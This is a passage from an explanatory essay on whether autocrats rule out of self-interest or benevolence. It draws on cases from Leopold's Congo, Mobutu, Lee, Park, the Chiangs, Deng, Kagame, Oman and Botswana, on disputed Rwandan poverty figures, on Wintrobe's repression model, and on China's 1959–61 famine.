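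The size of the selectorate affects how much a ruler has to pay supporters to stay loyal. Suppose a rival needs 100 supporters and could pick them from 100,000 party members. A supporter who deserts the ruler has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the rival's coalition, and so will stay loyal for fairly little. If the rival has to choose from 200 nobles, the chance is 1 in 2 and the ruler has to pay much more. A ruler with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate has the most money to spare. The theory does not determine how the ruler spends it, and a ruler who cared about subjects could spend it on clinics.

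### Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo

Leopold II seems to be an unusually clear test case because he ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time. In Belgium he had to work with ministers and an elected parliament. The Congo Free State was his personal colony from 1885 to 1908, and he had won other governments' consent to it partly by promising to end the slave trade there.

*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how Leopold II ran the Congo Free State. In 1891 and 1892, he declared all the land, and any raw materials found on it, state property. Demand for rubber was rising fast after the invention of the pneumatic tyre, and he granted huge areas to private companies. He held majority stakes in the two main rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise.

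The companies required each man to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. In one area, meeting this quota took around 10 days out of every 14. Armed sentries whipped or killed men who fell short, or held their families hostage. The sentries had to turn in a severed hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted it. Villagers with no time to tend their fields went hungry and became more vulnerable to disease.

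Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that about 10 million people, half of the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Historians dispute this number. Nobody had counted the population in 1880, so any total depends on a guess at its initial size. The estimate also covers five years before Leopold's state existed and twelve years after it ended, and it includes deaths from sleeping sickness, which was already spreading. It does not measure how many people Leopold's agents killed, though forced labour made both famine and disease worse.

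The harm is still visible. The companies' territories followed river basins, because Europeans knew little else about the interior when they drew the borders. Lowes and Montero used surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living just inside these borders with people just outside. Those inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and about a quarter less wealth, and their children were shorter for their age. Village chiefs there were less likely to have been elected and provided fewer public services. Similar comparisons at most other large river basins in the country showed smaller gaps, so geography probably isn't the reason. Migration might explain some of the gap, but they calculate that only very high migration could explain all of it. People outside the borders had also lived under Leopold, so the comparison measures only the extra damage the companies did.

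Olson's theory does not fit this case easily. Leopold owned the whole country, which should have given him an encompassing interest in it. But his income came from rubber, and he gained little from anything else the Congolese produced. The rubber vines were easy to destroy, and plantations elsewhere were about to end the Congo's near monopoly, so it paid to collect the rubber quickly. The companies had contracts for 30 and 50 years, but they had nearly exhausted the rubber by the time they left after 14 years.

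Selectorate theory fits better. Leopold needed the support of many Belgians to govern Belgium, but in the Congo he needed support only from soldiers and company agents, whose pay depended on how much rubber they collected.

A rival explanation is that Leopold cared about Belgians but not about Africans. He was a European king in an age of open racism, and he never visited the Congo. If this explanation is right, his values partly explain why he treated the two countries differently, and he might have treated the Belgians tolerably well even without a parliament.

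International condemnation forced Leopold to give up the Congo to the Belgian state in 1908, and what followed helps to separate these explanations. If his personal values had been the main cause of the abuses, they should have fallen sharply after he lost control. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, note that officials proclaimed a clean break, while the campaigner E. D. Morel saw "no change whatsoever". Their three case studies from one forested district between 1908 and 1914 include violence by a company and ruthless military repression, and support the view that much of the old system continued. Three incidents can't show how common abuse was across the colony, but they suggest that replacing Leopold was not enough to end it.

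Every major colonial power, including France, which had an elected parliament, granted territories to private companies. This is also evidence against explaining the outcome by one man's character, but both racism and selectorate theory could account for it. No European government needed Africans' votes, and racism was one reason Africans had none.

None of this excuses Leopold. The companies made enormous profits, so he could have demanded less rubber and remained king of Belgium and owner of the Congo. Although his position allowed him to use terror, a ruler who gave some weight to Congolese lives could have stopped.

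### How Mobutu stayed in power

Rulers who are neither foreign nor far away can also plunder a country, as Joseph Mobutu did in the Congo from 1965 to 1997. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*, quoted by Econlib (2014), describes almost unbroken economic decline under Mobutu, which continued after his overthrow. Mobutu expropriated foreign businesses, and corruption was rampant. Although he lavished money on Gbadolite, his government invested only 1.5 percent of its budget in Équateur, the region around it, according to Lowes and Montero.

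*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses a mathematical model to explain how a ruler who impoverishes almost everyone can stay in power. In the model, subjects can remove the ruler only if they act together. He prevents this by threatening to ruin any group that proposes a revolt and promising to pay the others if they refuse to join.

To see how the threat works, suppose the north and the south each produce 10 coins a year, and the ruler leaves each of them with 4. If they revolted together, they would each keep 10. But if the north proposes a revolt, the ruler can offer the south all 20 coins that the two provinces produce that year. If the south thinks only two years ahead, it will accept, because 20 coins now and 4 next year add up to more than 10 in each year. The north foresees this and keeps quiet, so the ruler never has to pay.

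If the south looks three years ahead, it will refuse, because 20 + 4 + 4 is less than 30. A ruler with another 10 coins a year from a mine could raise the offer to 30 and win back the south. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect plunder to be more common when rulers receive foreign aid or mineral income and when their opponents are shortsighted. Mobutu, for example, had income from copper and cobalt, as well as Western aid during the Cold War.

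He also used rewards and punishments on individual politicians. A court sentenced his foreign minister, Nguza Karl-i-Bond, to death for treason in 1977. Mobutu pardoned him and later made him prime minister. Nguza then fled abroad and denounced the regime, but he eventually returned and became Mobutu's ambassador to Washington. Plotting with an opponent is risky when he might accept a job from the ruler at any moment. The model explains only part of Mobutu's survival, since foreign troops also helped him defeat an invasion in 1978.

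Mobutu ruled for 32 years, long enough to recoup an investment in roads and schools. But he could not have known in 1965 that he would last that long, and a ruler who expects a coup every year may plunder for decades. His case shows that the length of a reign is a poor measure of how far ahead the ruler was looking, so it does not refute Olson.

### Whether autocrats govern for the long term

Millemaci and colleagues reasoned that an autocrat who wanted only revenue or popularity might pursue growth, but one who cared about subjects would also provide good schools and health care for everyone. They therefore looked for differences in these other policies. If benevolence explained why some autocracies grew fast, some autocracies should also do unusually well on schooling and health care.

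They combined six expert ratings of each country for each decade from 1960 to 2019. Three concern public services: how equal education and health care are, and whether government spending benefits the public or particular groups. The other three concern how leaders make decisions, such as whether they give reasons and respect counterarguments. Growth varied almost twice as widely among autocracies as among democracies. On the combined score, however, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given level. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scores for the 2010s.

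Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth in autocracies probably comes from self-interest rather than unusual benevolence. One objection is that their measure of benevolence counts respect for counterarguments, which is close to being part of democracy, so a kind autocrat who explained nothing would score badly. They repeated the analysis with only the measure's three ratings of public services, and most results held. However, the shorter measure no longer predicted increases in public investment, which they had used to check that the full measure was meaningful.

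A more basic problem is that the ratings measure policies, not motives. A selfish ruler may educate everyone because educated workers pay more tax, and a kind ruler of a poor country may be unable to afford to. Comparing autocracies with democracies also leaves open how much autocrats differ from one another. Autocracies varied about as much as democracies in the equality of education and health care, and more on the other four ratings. There could be benevolent autocrats who make a real difference to their subjects even if their countries score no higher than a democracy like Norway.

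### When incentives leave room for values

Incentives determine what a ruler does when any other choice would mean losing power. In the small kingdom with a 50 percent tax, the ruler collects 25 coins a year. If the palace guard demands all 25 and will overthrow any ruler who pays less, a kind ruler has to tax as heavily as a greedy one. A ruler who cut the tax to 40 percent would collect only 24 coins and lose the throne, probably to someone who would raise the tax again.

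If 15 coins are enough to satisfy the guard, the ruler can choose a lower tax, and even slight benevolence can make subjects much better off. Cutting the tax from 50 to 40 percent costs the ruler 1 coin and leaves subjects with 36 coins instead of 25, or 44 percent more. A ruler who valued a subject's coin only a sixth as much as one in the treasury would still choose the lower tax. Small changes near the revenue-maximising rate cost a ruler very little, so a slightly kind ruler may treat subjects quite differently from a completely selfish one.

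Values matter even more when the ruler has no selfish reason to build. In the bigger kingdom, a selfish ruler who took half of output produced a net gain of 75 coins from roads. One who also valued each coin that subjects kept at half a coin would produce about 94. If both rulers lived off a mine and did not tax their subjects, the selfish one would build no roads and the kinder one would still produce a gain of 75. The same difference in values therefore raises the country's gain by about 19 coins when the rulers tax output and by 75 when they live off a mine.

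## Autocrats credited with development

Admirers of strong rulers usually argue from famous cases, such as Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore or Deng Xiaoping's China. Judging what such a case shows requires knowing what improved, how reliably it was measured, and how much liberty subjects lost and violence they suffered. It also requires knowing what else could explain the improvement, and whether there is evidence that the ruler cared about subjects for their own sake.

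### Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per person grew by about 6 percent a year, and infant deaths fell from about 35 per 1,000 births to about 7. The share of residents living in government-built flats rose from less than a tenth in 1960 to nearly nine-tenths by 1990. These gains are not in doubt, because births, deaths and flats are easy to count in a small city.

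Lee's rule harmed Singaporeans mostly by restricting their liberty. In February 1963 the police arrested more than 100 left-wing politicians, trade unionists and students, and held many of them for years without trial. Chia Thye Poh, an opposition member of parliament arrested in 1966, spent 23 years in detention without trial. Lee held regular elections, but his party won every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1980, and his government's critics risked bankruptcy from libel suits. Political killings were almost unknown, unlike in South Korea, Taiwan, China and Rwanda.

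Lee also started with advantages. Singapore lies on the main shipping route between the Indian Ocean and the Pacific, and the British left it a large port, working courts and a trained civil service. It was already one of the richest cities in Asia. Much of the industrial policy came from his finance minister, Goh Keng Swee, and a Dutch adviser, Albert Winsemius. Growth also depended on heavy saving, much of it compulsory. By 1984, workers and employers together had to pay the equivalent of half of wages into a state-run fund. Income figures therefore overstate how much living standards had improved at the time.

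Lee Kuan Yew lived modestly and let investigators pursue his own ministers for corruption, so he was not a plunderer. But Singapore had no minerals and its income depended on foreign companies that could leave, so even a selfish ruler who planned to stay in power would have wanted honest officials and healthy workers.

### Park Chung Hee and heavy industry

General Park seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until his intelligence chief shot him in October 1979. Exports rose from about $40 million a year to about $15 billion, and life expectancy rose by roughly ten years. Foreign buyers recorded the same trade, so Park's officials could not have invented the export figures.

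Park Chung-hee's rule was much more violent than Lee Kuan Yew's. From 1972 he could rule by decree and choose a third of the legislature himself. His agents kidnapped the opposition leader Kim Dae-jung from a Tokyo hotel in 1973. In April 1975 the government hanged eight men for an alleged communist plot, less than a day after their final appeal failed. A Seoul court cleared them in 2007. The police also broke strikes, which kept wages lower than they might have been with free unions.

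Park's most distinctive policy was a drive, begun in 1973, to build up heavy industry, including steel, ships, machinery and chemicals. The government gave chosen industries cheap loans and tax breaks. Economists have long disagreed about whether such policies caused East Asia's growth. VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* notes that in Latin America and Africa, favoured firms and officials often used them for private gain.

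*Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) tested the Korean version by comparing industries that the government targeted with those it did not, before, during and after Park's industrial drive. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive in world markets. Industries that bought their products, as carmakers buy steel, also gained. Both benefits continued after Park's death, when the policy ended, which suggests that the targeted industries had not grown only because of the subsidies.

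This is good evidence that the drive changed what South Korea produced, but weaker evidence about how much richer it made the country. A loan to a steelworks might otherwise have gone to a textile firm. If the drive held back the other industries, the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the national gain. Lane's comparison also can't show whether another ruler would have chosen the same policy.

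Park Chung-hee had strong reasons to industrialise South Korea, whatever he felt about his subjects. In 1968, North Korean commandos sent to kill him came within a few hundred metres of his residence. In 1971, the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea, which made it urgent for the country to produce its own weapons. Steelworks and shipyards supported weapons production as well as economic growth.

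### The Chiangs in Taiwan

Chiang Kai-shek ruled Taiwan from 1949, when he lost mainland China to the communists, until he died in 1975. His son Chiang Ching-kuo was president from 1978 to 1988. Income per person grew by about 5.5 percent a year under the father and almost 7 percent under the son. Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the estimated effect on growth from zero for only a few leaders, including both Chiangs, Lee and Park.

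Chiang Kai-shek's government ruled Taiwan by terror. In 1947, two years before Chiang arrived, his troops put down an uprising on the island, and a government inquiry later estimated that they killed 18,000 to 28,000 people. Martial law then lasted 38 years. Military courts imprisoned thousands of suspected communists and critics and had more than a thousand executed.

Chiang's most admired policy was land reform. From 1949, the government limited rents to 37.5 percent of the main crop, when many tenants had been paying half or more. In 1953 it made landlords sell most of their rented land, which it resold to the tenants. Tenants benefited immediately, but it is less clear how much the reform added to Taiwan's later industrial growth.

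Chiang had done very little for tenants on the mainland. His government passed a law in 1930 with the same 37.5 percent limit on rents as the later reform in Taiwan, but hardly enforced it. Landlords were among his supporters on the mainland, whereas in Taiwan most were locals with no influence in his party. He had also just lost a civil war to an army of peasants, which gave him new reasons to fear rural anger, and American advisers were pressing for reform. His concern for tenants probably did not grow much at the age of 61, so the changes in his position and beliefs explain the reform better than his values do.

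Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, is harder to interpret. He had run the secret police, yet he let an opposition party form in 1986 and ended martial law in 1987. He also said nobody in his family would succeed him. He was not acting like a man trying to keep power for his dynasty. But protest was growing, and relations with Washington had suffered after gangsters working with Taiwan's military intelligence murdered a critical writer in California in 1984. He was also very ill, so he had less personal power to lose.

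### What East Asia's rulers had in common

Several neighbours grew fast at the same time, which suggests that they shared some cause other than exceptional rulers. One possible cause is external threat. South Korea faced the North, Taiwan faced communist China, and Singapore faced an armed campaign by Indonesia from 1963 to 1966 and had to leave Malaysia in 1965. A ruler who might lose a war needs factories, tax revenue and literate recruits, and takes a greater risk by leaving the army to incompetent friends.

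Land reform may also have helped. South Korea carried out most of its land reform in 1950, eleven years before Park's coup, so he inherited a countryside without powerful landlords. Singapore had too little farmland for land reform to matter.

American aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, and Taiwan received about $1.5 billion in economic aid between 1951 and 1965. But South Korea grew fairly slowly when aid was at its height and much faster once it declined, which is evidence against the idea that aid caused the boom. Aid may still have prevented collapse and paid for schools whose pupils later worked in the factories. American willingness to buy the region's exports probably mattered more.

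Taiwan and South Korea had also inherited capable states. Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and Korea from 1910 to 1945, and left railways, land registers and a bureaucracy that reached into the villages. Japanese rule was harsh, but it gave later rulers officials who could carry out policy, and many African rulers lacked such officials.

North Korea shows that these advantages were not enough. Kim Il-sung also faced a hostile neighbour, redistributed land and received generous foreign aid, in his case from the Soviet Union and China. He inherited most of the heavy industry Japan had built in Korea. Yet North Korea ended up far poorer than the South. Human decisions made the difference, although Kim's choice of a planned economy may reflect a mistaken belief about what would make Koreans prosper.

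Japan shows that the boom did not require an autocrat. In Easterly and Pennings' figures, income per person grew by about 8 percent a year under the three elected prime ministers who governed between 1957 and 1972, faster than under Lee, Park or either Chiang. One of them, Hayato Ikeda, set out to double incomes within ten years and had to persuade voters he could. Japan had more industrial experience to build on, so the comparison does not prove that democracy would have worked equally well in South Korea, but it makes it hard to argue that growth on this scale required Park's repression.

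### Deng, the farmers and the local officials

China had suffered a catastrophic famine under Mao and was still very poor when Deng became its most powerful leader in December 1978. Over the next six years, the grain harvest rose from about 305 million tonnes to 407 million, and real rural incomes more than doubled. The exact growth figures for later years are uncertain because local officials gained promotion by reporting success, but hundreds of millions of people clearly escaped severe poverty.

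Farmers made the crucial early change themselves, although Deng usually gets the credit. Under Mao, villagers worked collective fields and shared the harvest. In late 1978, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly agreed to divide the land and let each family keep what it grew beyond its quota. They promised to raise one another's children if the authorities jailed or executed anyone for it. Farmers elsewhere were doing similar things, and provincial leaders such as Wan Li in Anhui protected them.

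The party leadership was slow to accept farming by individual households. The meeting of December 1978 that is usually taken as the start of Deng's reforms still prohibited it. Deng spoke in favour of it in 1980, and the party fully endorsed it only in 1982, when a large share of villages had already adopted it. Rural factories owned by townships and villages then grew very rapidly, and Deng said in 1987 that the central leadership had not expected this and could not claim the credit.

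Deng still mattered. Farmers had also divided the land in the early 1960s to escape the famine, but Mao stopped them. They wanted much the same thing in 1980, and Deng's contribution was largely to let them continue what was working and to protect the officials who had allowed it. That made an enormous difference to hundreds of millions of people. Another successor to Mao might have done the same, though Hua Guofeng, who held the top posts before Deng, opposed household farming.

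Deng had defended household farming in 1962, so his support for it in 1980 reflected a consistent belief about what raises harvests, not just convenience. It doesn't show whether he wanted bigger harvests for the farmers' sake, for China's power or to save the party. Under his leadership, the state introduced the one-child policy, and doctors performed about 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them forced. In June 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand. He put the party's hold on power above his subjects' lives, though he may have believed that the party's fall would bring chaos and more deaths.

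### Kagame and Rwanda's children

Paul Kagame commanded the rebel army that ended Rwanda's 1994 genocide, in which extremists from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. He has dominated the government since then and has been president since 2000.

The best evidence in his favour is that far fewer children die. Of every 1,000 children born, 196 died before the age of five in 2000, 76 in 2010 and 36 in 2025, according to Umunota's report on the national health surveys. *Next wave of interventions to reduce under-five mortality in Rwanda* suggests that the fall of about 70 percent between 2000 and 2011 may be the fastest ever documented. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda reported in *The Seventh Rwanda Demographic and Health Survey* (2025) that between the surveys of 2019–20 and 2025, maternal deaths fell from 203 to 149 per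 100,000 births, and the share of young children too short for their age fell from 33 to 27 percent.

Part of the early fall was recovery from the genocide and the war. Child mortality had been about 150 per 1,000 around 1990, a level Rwanda regained only in 2005. Foreign donors also paid for much of the health system, and child deaths fell across Africa. The decline from 150 to 36 is still exceptional, and government policy clearly contributed. *Public Health Achievements in Rwanda* reports that a community insurance scheme helped raise coverage from 27 percent of people in 2004 to 74 percent in 2007 and more than 85 percent by 2025. Kagame and much of his inner circle are Tutsi, but the scheme reached poor villages across the country, where most people are Hutu, so it does not look like favouritism towards his own group.

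### Rwanda's disputed poverty figures

The evidence on poverty is much weaker. Official figures show the share of Rwandans in poverty falling by about 7 percentage points between 2011 and 2014, but critics say it rose. They disagree about the inflation figure used to convert 2011 household spending into 2014 prices. The poverty line in 2014 was 159,375 francs a year per adult. If prices rose by 4.2 percent, a person who spent 150,000 francs in 2011 spent the equivalent of 156,300 in 2014 prices, which is below the line. If prices rose by 13.8 percent, the equivalent is 170,700 francs, which is above it. With a lower inflation figure, more people count as poor in 2011, so the later trend looks better.

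ROAPE, the website of the Review of African Political Economy, published calculations by critics who applied different inflation figures to the statistics office's own data:

| Price rise assumed, 2011–2014 | Poor in 2011 | Poor in 2014 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2%, implied by the official data | 46.0% | 39.1% | −6.9 |
| 13.8%, stated in the official report | 40.5% | 39.1% | −1.4 |
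| 23%, national consumer price index | 35.1% | 39.1% | +4.0 |
| 32%, food prices in the household survey | 32.4% | 39.1% | +6.7 |
| 36.6%, food prices from the agriculture ministry | 29.8% | 39.1% | +9.3 |

The critics say the gap between the 4.2 percent used and the 13.8 percent stated is direct evidence of manipulation. The statistics office answered that its cost-of-living index follows what people buy in each province and month, and that comparing it with the consumer price index may not be meaningful. Fatima and Yoshida, in *Revisiting the Poverty Trend in Rwanda*, supported the official finding that poverty had declined. The World Bank's *Q&A on Rwanda Poverty Statistics* (2019) defended the method and found no clear sign of manipulation, but acknowledged that the two measures put inflation at about 5 percent and 23 percent, and that the difference needed more research.

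The critics make the stronger case about the poverty trend. Both sides agree that the official calculation implies very low inflation, and whether poverty fell depends on that inflation figure. Prices in the capital followed the national index, so the official figure can be right only if prices elsewhere hardly rose, but data from the survey and the agriculture ministry show food prices rising by a third. The charge of fraud is less well supported, because a mismatch between a report and its data can be a mistake, and the statistics office had published the data in which the critics found the mismatch.

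Newer figures suggest that poverty in Rwanda fell after 2017, but they don't show what happened between 2011 and 2014. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Poverty Profile* (2025) puts poverty at 27.4 percent in 2024. The institute had changed its method too much to compare this directly with earlier surveys, so it used a statistical model to estimate what the new method would have shown in 2017, and got 39.8 percent. The model assumes that the household characteristics it uses were linked to spending in the same way in both years. Employment and access to electricity also improved, which makes some decline plausible.

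### Repression and the war in Congo

Kagame won 99 percent of the vote in 2024. BusinessDay reports that Diane Rwigara, who tried to run against him in 2017, spent 12 months in jail and told a reporter that officials stage what visitors see. Exile has not protected his opponents. Someone strangled his former intelligence chief Patrick Karegeya in a Johannesburg hotel around New Year 2014. Rwanda's government denied responsibility, but Kagame said soon afterwards that people who betray the country face consequences. In 2020 an agent tricked Paul Rusesabagina, the hotel manager whose story inspired the film *Hotel Rwanda*, into boarding a plane to Kigali, where a court sentenced him to 25 years for terrorism. Kagame commuted the sentence in 2023 after American pressure.

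The worst harm has fallen on people outside Rwanda. Its army has repeatedly fought in eastern Congo since 1996, and it backs M23, a rebel group that captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. The Associated Press reported that United Nations experts estimated 14,000 to 18,000 Rwandan troops were in Congo's two Kivu provinces in late 2025, and found that Rwanda exercised significant control over M23. The experts named M23 the leading perpetrator of sexual violence in the conflict. Human Rights Watch accused both the rebels and the Rwandan army of numerous war crimes, according to Africanews' *M23 and Rwandan army committed war crimes, HRW report alleges* (2026).

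The presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in December 2025, but the fighting continued. In March 2026 the United States sanctioned the Rwandan army, which the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Rwanda Officials* accuses of training the M23 rebels and fighting beside them. Human Rights Watch's *New US Sanctions Target Rwanda's Abusive Role in Eastern Congo* (2026) reports that in October the United States also sanctioned Rwanda's Ministry of Defence and a bank that had handled payments for the army and M23. In early December 2026 the rebels took the town of Luvungi on their way towards Uvira, and at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi, according to ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026).

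Rwanda denies backing M23 and says it is defending itself against Hutu militias in Congo, some of whose members took part in the genocide. The threat is real, since United Nations experts found that Congo's army was still cooperating with one of these militias. But they also found that M23 was smuggling minerals to Rwanda from the mines it controlled, which self-defence doesn't require. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) describes coltan, an ore used in electronics, as Rwanda's "de facto reward".

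A ruler who cared about Rwandans but not at all about the Congolese could have produced this whole record, and so could one who cared only about power. Critics writing for ROAPE argue that the government uses its success against poverty to justify authoritarian rule and deflect criticism. Rwanda's dependence on aid also gives the government a strong reason to impress donors. Saving children's lives impresses them, but a benevolent ruler would do it too. Kagame's motives at home remain uncertain, but his conduct in Congo makes it very hard to regard him as benevolent towards people in general.

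### Oman under father and son

Oman is the closest thing to an experiment in which only the ruler changed. Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled from 1932 until July 1970, when his son Qaboos overthrew him with British help. Qaboos had the same absolute powers as his father and faced the same war against rebels in the south.

Said had allowed just three primary schools, for about 900 boys. Medical care was scarce outside an American missionary hospital near the capital, and about one child in five died before the age of five. By 1980 there were several hundred schools with about 100,000 pupils, including many girls. By 1990 fewer than one child in twenty died that young. The early mortality figures are rough estimates, since Oman held no census until 1993, but measurement error could not explain a change this large. The United Nations ranked Oman first among 135 countries for progress in income, health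 and schooling between 1970 and 2010.

Oil paid for this, so the question is how much of it would have happened under Said. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, and the world price roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974. Said and his son Qaboos each had three years of oil income before that increase. Said planned a few projects but opened hardly any schools. Under Qaboos, school enrolment rose from about 900 to more than 20,000 before the price jumped. Oil income also rose during those years, but by much less than 20-fold, so the early expansion was mostly due to the change of ruler. The later growth required both oil money and a ruler willing to spend it.

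The comparison is imperfect. Britain supported the coup partly because Said refused to develop the country and was losing the war. It would hardly have helped a son who intended to govern the same way, so the change of ruler shows what happens when outsiders choose a successor who is willing to spend. In 1966, Britain had similarly helped to remove the ruler of Abu Dhabi, who was also reluctant to spend oil money. His brother Zayed replaced him and quickly built schools and hospitals.

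Sultan Qaboos gave Omani children schools, but he was not necessarily kinder than his father, Said. Said had inherited a heavily indebted state and was determined never to borrow again. He also reportedly believed that educated subjects would rebel. Qaboos faced the same rebellion as his father and concluded instead that people with clinics and schools would have less reason to join it. He kept absolute power until his death in 2020 and never allowed political parties. Both men may have wanted above all to keep the throne and disagreed about how to do it. If so, Qaboos provided schools more because of his beliefs than because of his values.

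### Seretse Khama and the diamonds

Khama led Botswana from independence in 1966 until his death in 1980. He faced competitive elections, so he was not an autocrat, but his party won by large margins and parliament rarely obstructed him. At independence, Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world, with only a few kilometres of paved road. Easterly and Pennings cite research that found Botswana had the world's highest average growth per person over the 35 years before 2000. The press was free, and Khama did not imprison his opponents. But the gains were very unequal, and the San people of the Kalahari benefited least.

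Diamonds provided most of the money, but they do not explain why the government used it well, since diamonds also helped pay for civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone. Botswana also had an old custom of public assemblies at which people could criticise their chiefs. Growth remained high under Khama's successor, Quett Masire, who had been his deputy and finance minister. This suggests that Khama shares the credit with other leaders and with the institutions they worked in.

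Khama's case provides unusually good evidence about motive. He was born heir to the chieftaincy of the Bangwato, the largest of the country's main groups. In 1967 his government transferred mineral rights from the tribes to the nation. That same year, prospectors found a huge diamond deposit at Orapa, on Bangwato land. A leader who cared mainly about his own group would have tried to keep the rights in its hands. Khama did gain politically, since the transfer weakened rival chiefs and gave the central government its income. His party had also promised the transfer before anyone knew about the diamonds at Orapa. But he kept the promise after the discovery and spent much of the money on schools, roads and clinics throughout the country.

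### What a list of successes leaves out

In most of these cases, self-interest and benevolence would have led to many of the same policies. Lee needed foreign investors, Park needed weapons, Chiang needed to avoid rural unrest, and Kagame needs donors, so their successes are little evidence of whether they cared about their subjects. Khama's treatment of the diamonds is better evidence because he had something to gain by acting differently. The killings in Seoul and Beijing show that Park and Deng put their own or their party's power above some of their subjects' lives, but either man might have told himself that order would save more people in the end.

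Studying only the autocrats who succeeded can also make benevolence seem more effective than it is. Suppose that 100 autocrats take power, 50 of them benevolent, and that 10 develop their countries, 6 of them benevolent. The benevolent rulers' chance of success is 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for the others. Anyone who studies only the 10 successes will see that most were benevolent and think that benevolence works, because the 44 benevolent rulers who failed are left out.

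A fairer method is to choose which rulers to study by what people could have known when each one took power. Ne Win, a general who seized power in Burma in 1962, looked rather like Park, who had done the same in South Korea the year before. Both were Japanese-trained nationalist officers who threw out civilian politicians and promised to rebuild a poor country. Burma had fertile land and had been the world's largest exporter of rice. Ne Win nationalised most of the economy and cut the country off from foreign trade, and by 1987 the United Nations classed Burma among the world's least developed countries.

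Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania until 1985, is missing from the usual lists for the same reason. He lived simply, greatly expanded schooling and gave up power voluntarily, and even many of his critics thought him sincere. He also banned rival parties, and in the 1970s his officials moved millions of farmers into planned villages, often by force and sometimes by burning their old homes. Harvests suffered. Nyerere was probably a better example of a benevolent autocrat than Park or Deng, but Tanzania remained very poor under him.

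## Repression, famine and mass killing

A ruler's values may be easier to see in violence than in growth. Selfish and kind rulers both profit from a growing economy, and export prices or the weather can hide a ruler's effect on it. Killing depends much more directly on orders than growth does. Soviet records list about 353,000 executions for political crimes in 1937 and 329,000 in 1938. Stalin's leadership called off the mass arrests in November 1938, and executions fell to about 2,600 in 1939. Stalin had presumably not become kinder, so violence also depends on what a ruler thinks it will achieve.

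### Rulers who want palaces and rulers who want power

Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, modelled how two kinds of autocrat use repression. A tinpot wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and seeks only enough power to stay in office. A totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. Both get power from repression, such as bans on newspapers and opposition parties, and from loyalty. People give loyalty partly in return for favours, and are more loyal when the economy does well.

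In a simple version, suppose that power equals repression times loyalty, and that loyalty equals the state of the economy (10 in a normal year) minus repression. The tinpot needs 16 units of power to survive, so he uses 2 units of repression, which leaves 8 units of loyalty. The totalitarian increases repression to 5 units, beyond which the lost loyalty would reduce his power.

| State of the economy | Tinpot's repression | Totalitarian's repression |
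|---|---|---|
| Boom (12) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Normal (10) | 2 | 5 |
| Slump (8) | 4 | 4 |

In a boom, a tinpot dictator has more loyalty than he needs, so he spends less on police and more on himself. In a slump, he has to replace the lost loyalty with force or fall from power. A totalitarian ruler represses more in a boom and less in a slump, because repression and loyalty reinforce each other, so a boom makes each extra unit of repression more effective.

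Wintrobe's full model allows a little repression to increase loyalty, because it makes dealing with the opposition risky. Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, set out the steps. If B is power, L loyalty and R repression, the totalitarian stops adding repression when

B_R + B_L × (dL/dR) = 0

Here B_R and B_L are the power gained from one more unit of repression and loyalty, respectively. Both are positive, so dL/dR must be negative. The totalitarian therefore always represses so heavily that more repression would reduce loyalty. Growth increases L, which raises B_R and lowers B_L. The sum becomes positive, so the totalitarian represses more.

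Islam and Winer tested these predictions using data from 128 countries for 1967 to 1992. As predicted, growth reduced freedom in the countries they classed as totalitarian, and economic decline reduced it under tinpots. But growth sometimes appeared to reduce freedom under tinpots too, which the model does not predict. The test provides little evidence about what rulers wanted, because Islam and Winer had no measure of that. They classed the least free countries of 1988 as totalitarian and the moderately unfree ones as tinpots.

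Even a successful test would not identify kind rulers. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, concluded that benevolent autocrats, whom he calls timocrats, also relax repression in good times. How rulers behave in a slump might reveal more. Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, a review of Wintrobe's book on dictatorship, reports his view that the Shah of Iran made a tinpot's classic error by relaxing repression as the economy worsened. The Shah, who lost his throne in 1979, later wrote that a king could not save his throne by shedding his people's blood. This was partly self-justification, since his troops had already killed many protesters, but if he held back from a massacre that might have saved his rule, he was not maximising his time in power.

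### China, 1959–61

Responsibility is harder to judge in a famine, because a ruler can cause one without wanting anyone to die. China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to estimates cited in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). It happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. The state had merged farms into communes and banned private grain trade. It took part of each harvest to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery.

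The countryside as a whole still had enough food. Meng and colleagues calculate that the 1959 harvest left villagers with an average of about 2,300 calories a day after the state took its share, almost three times what they needed to stay alive. Yet death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person. Meng and colleagues argue that this happened because the state fixed each region's deliveries in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions.

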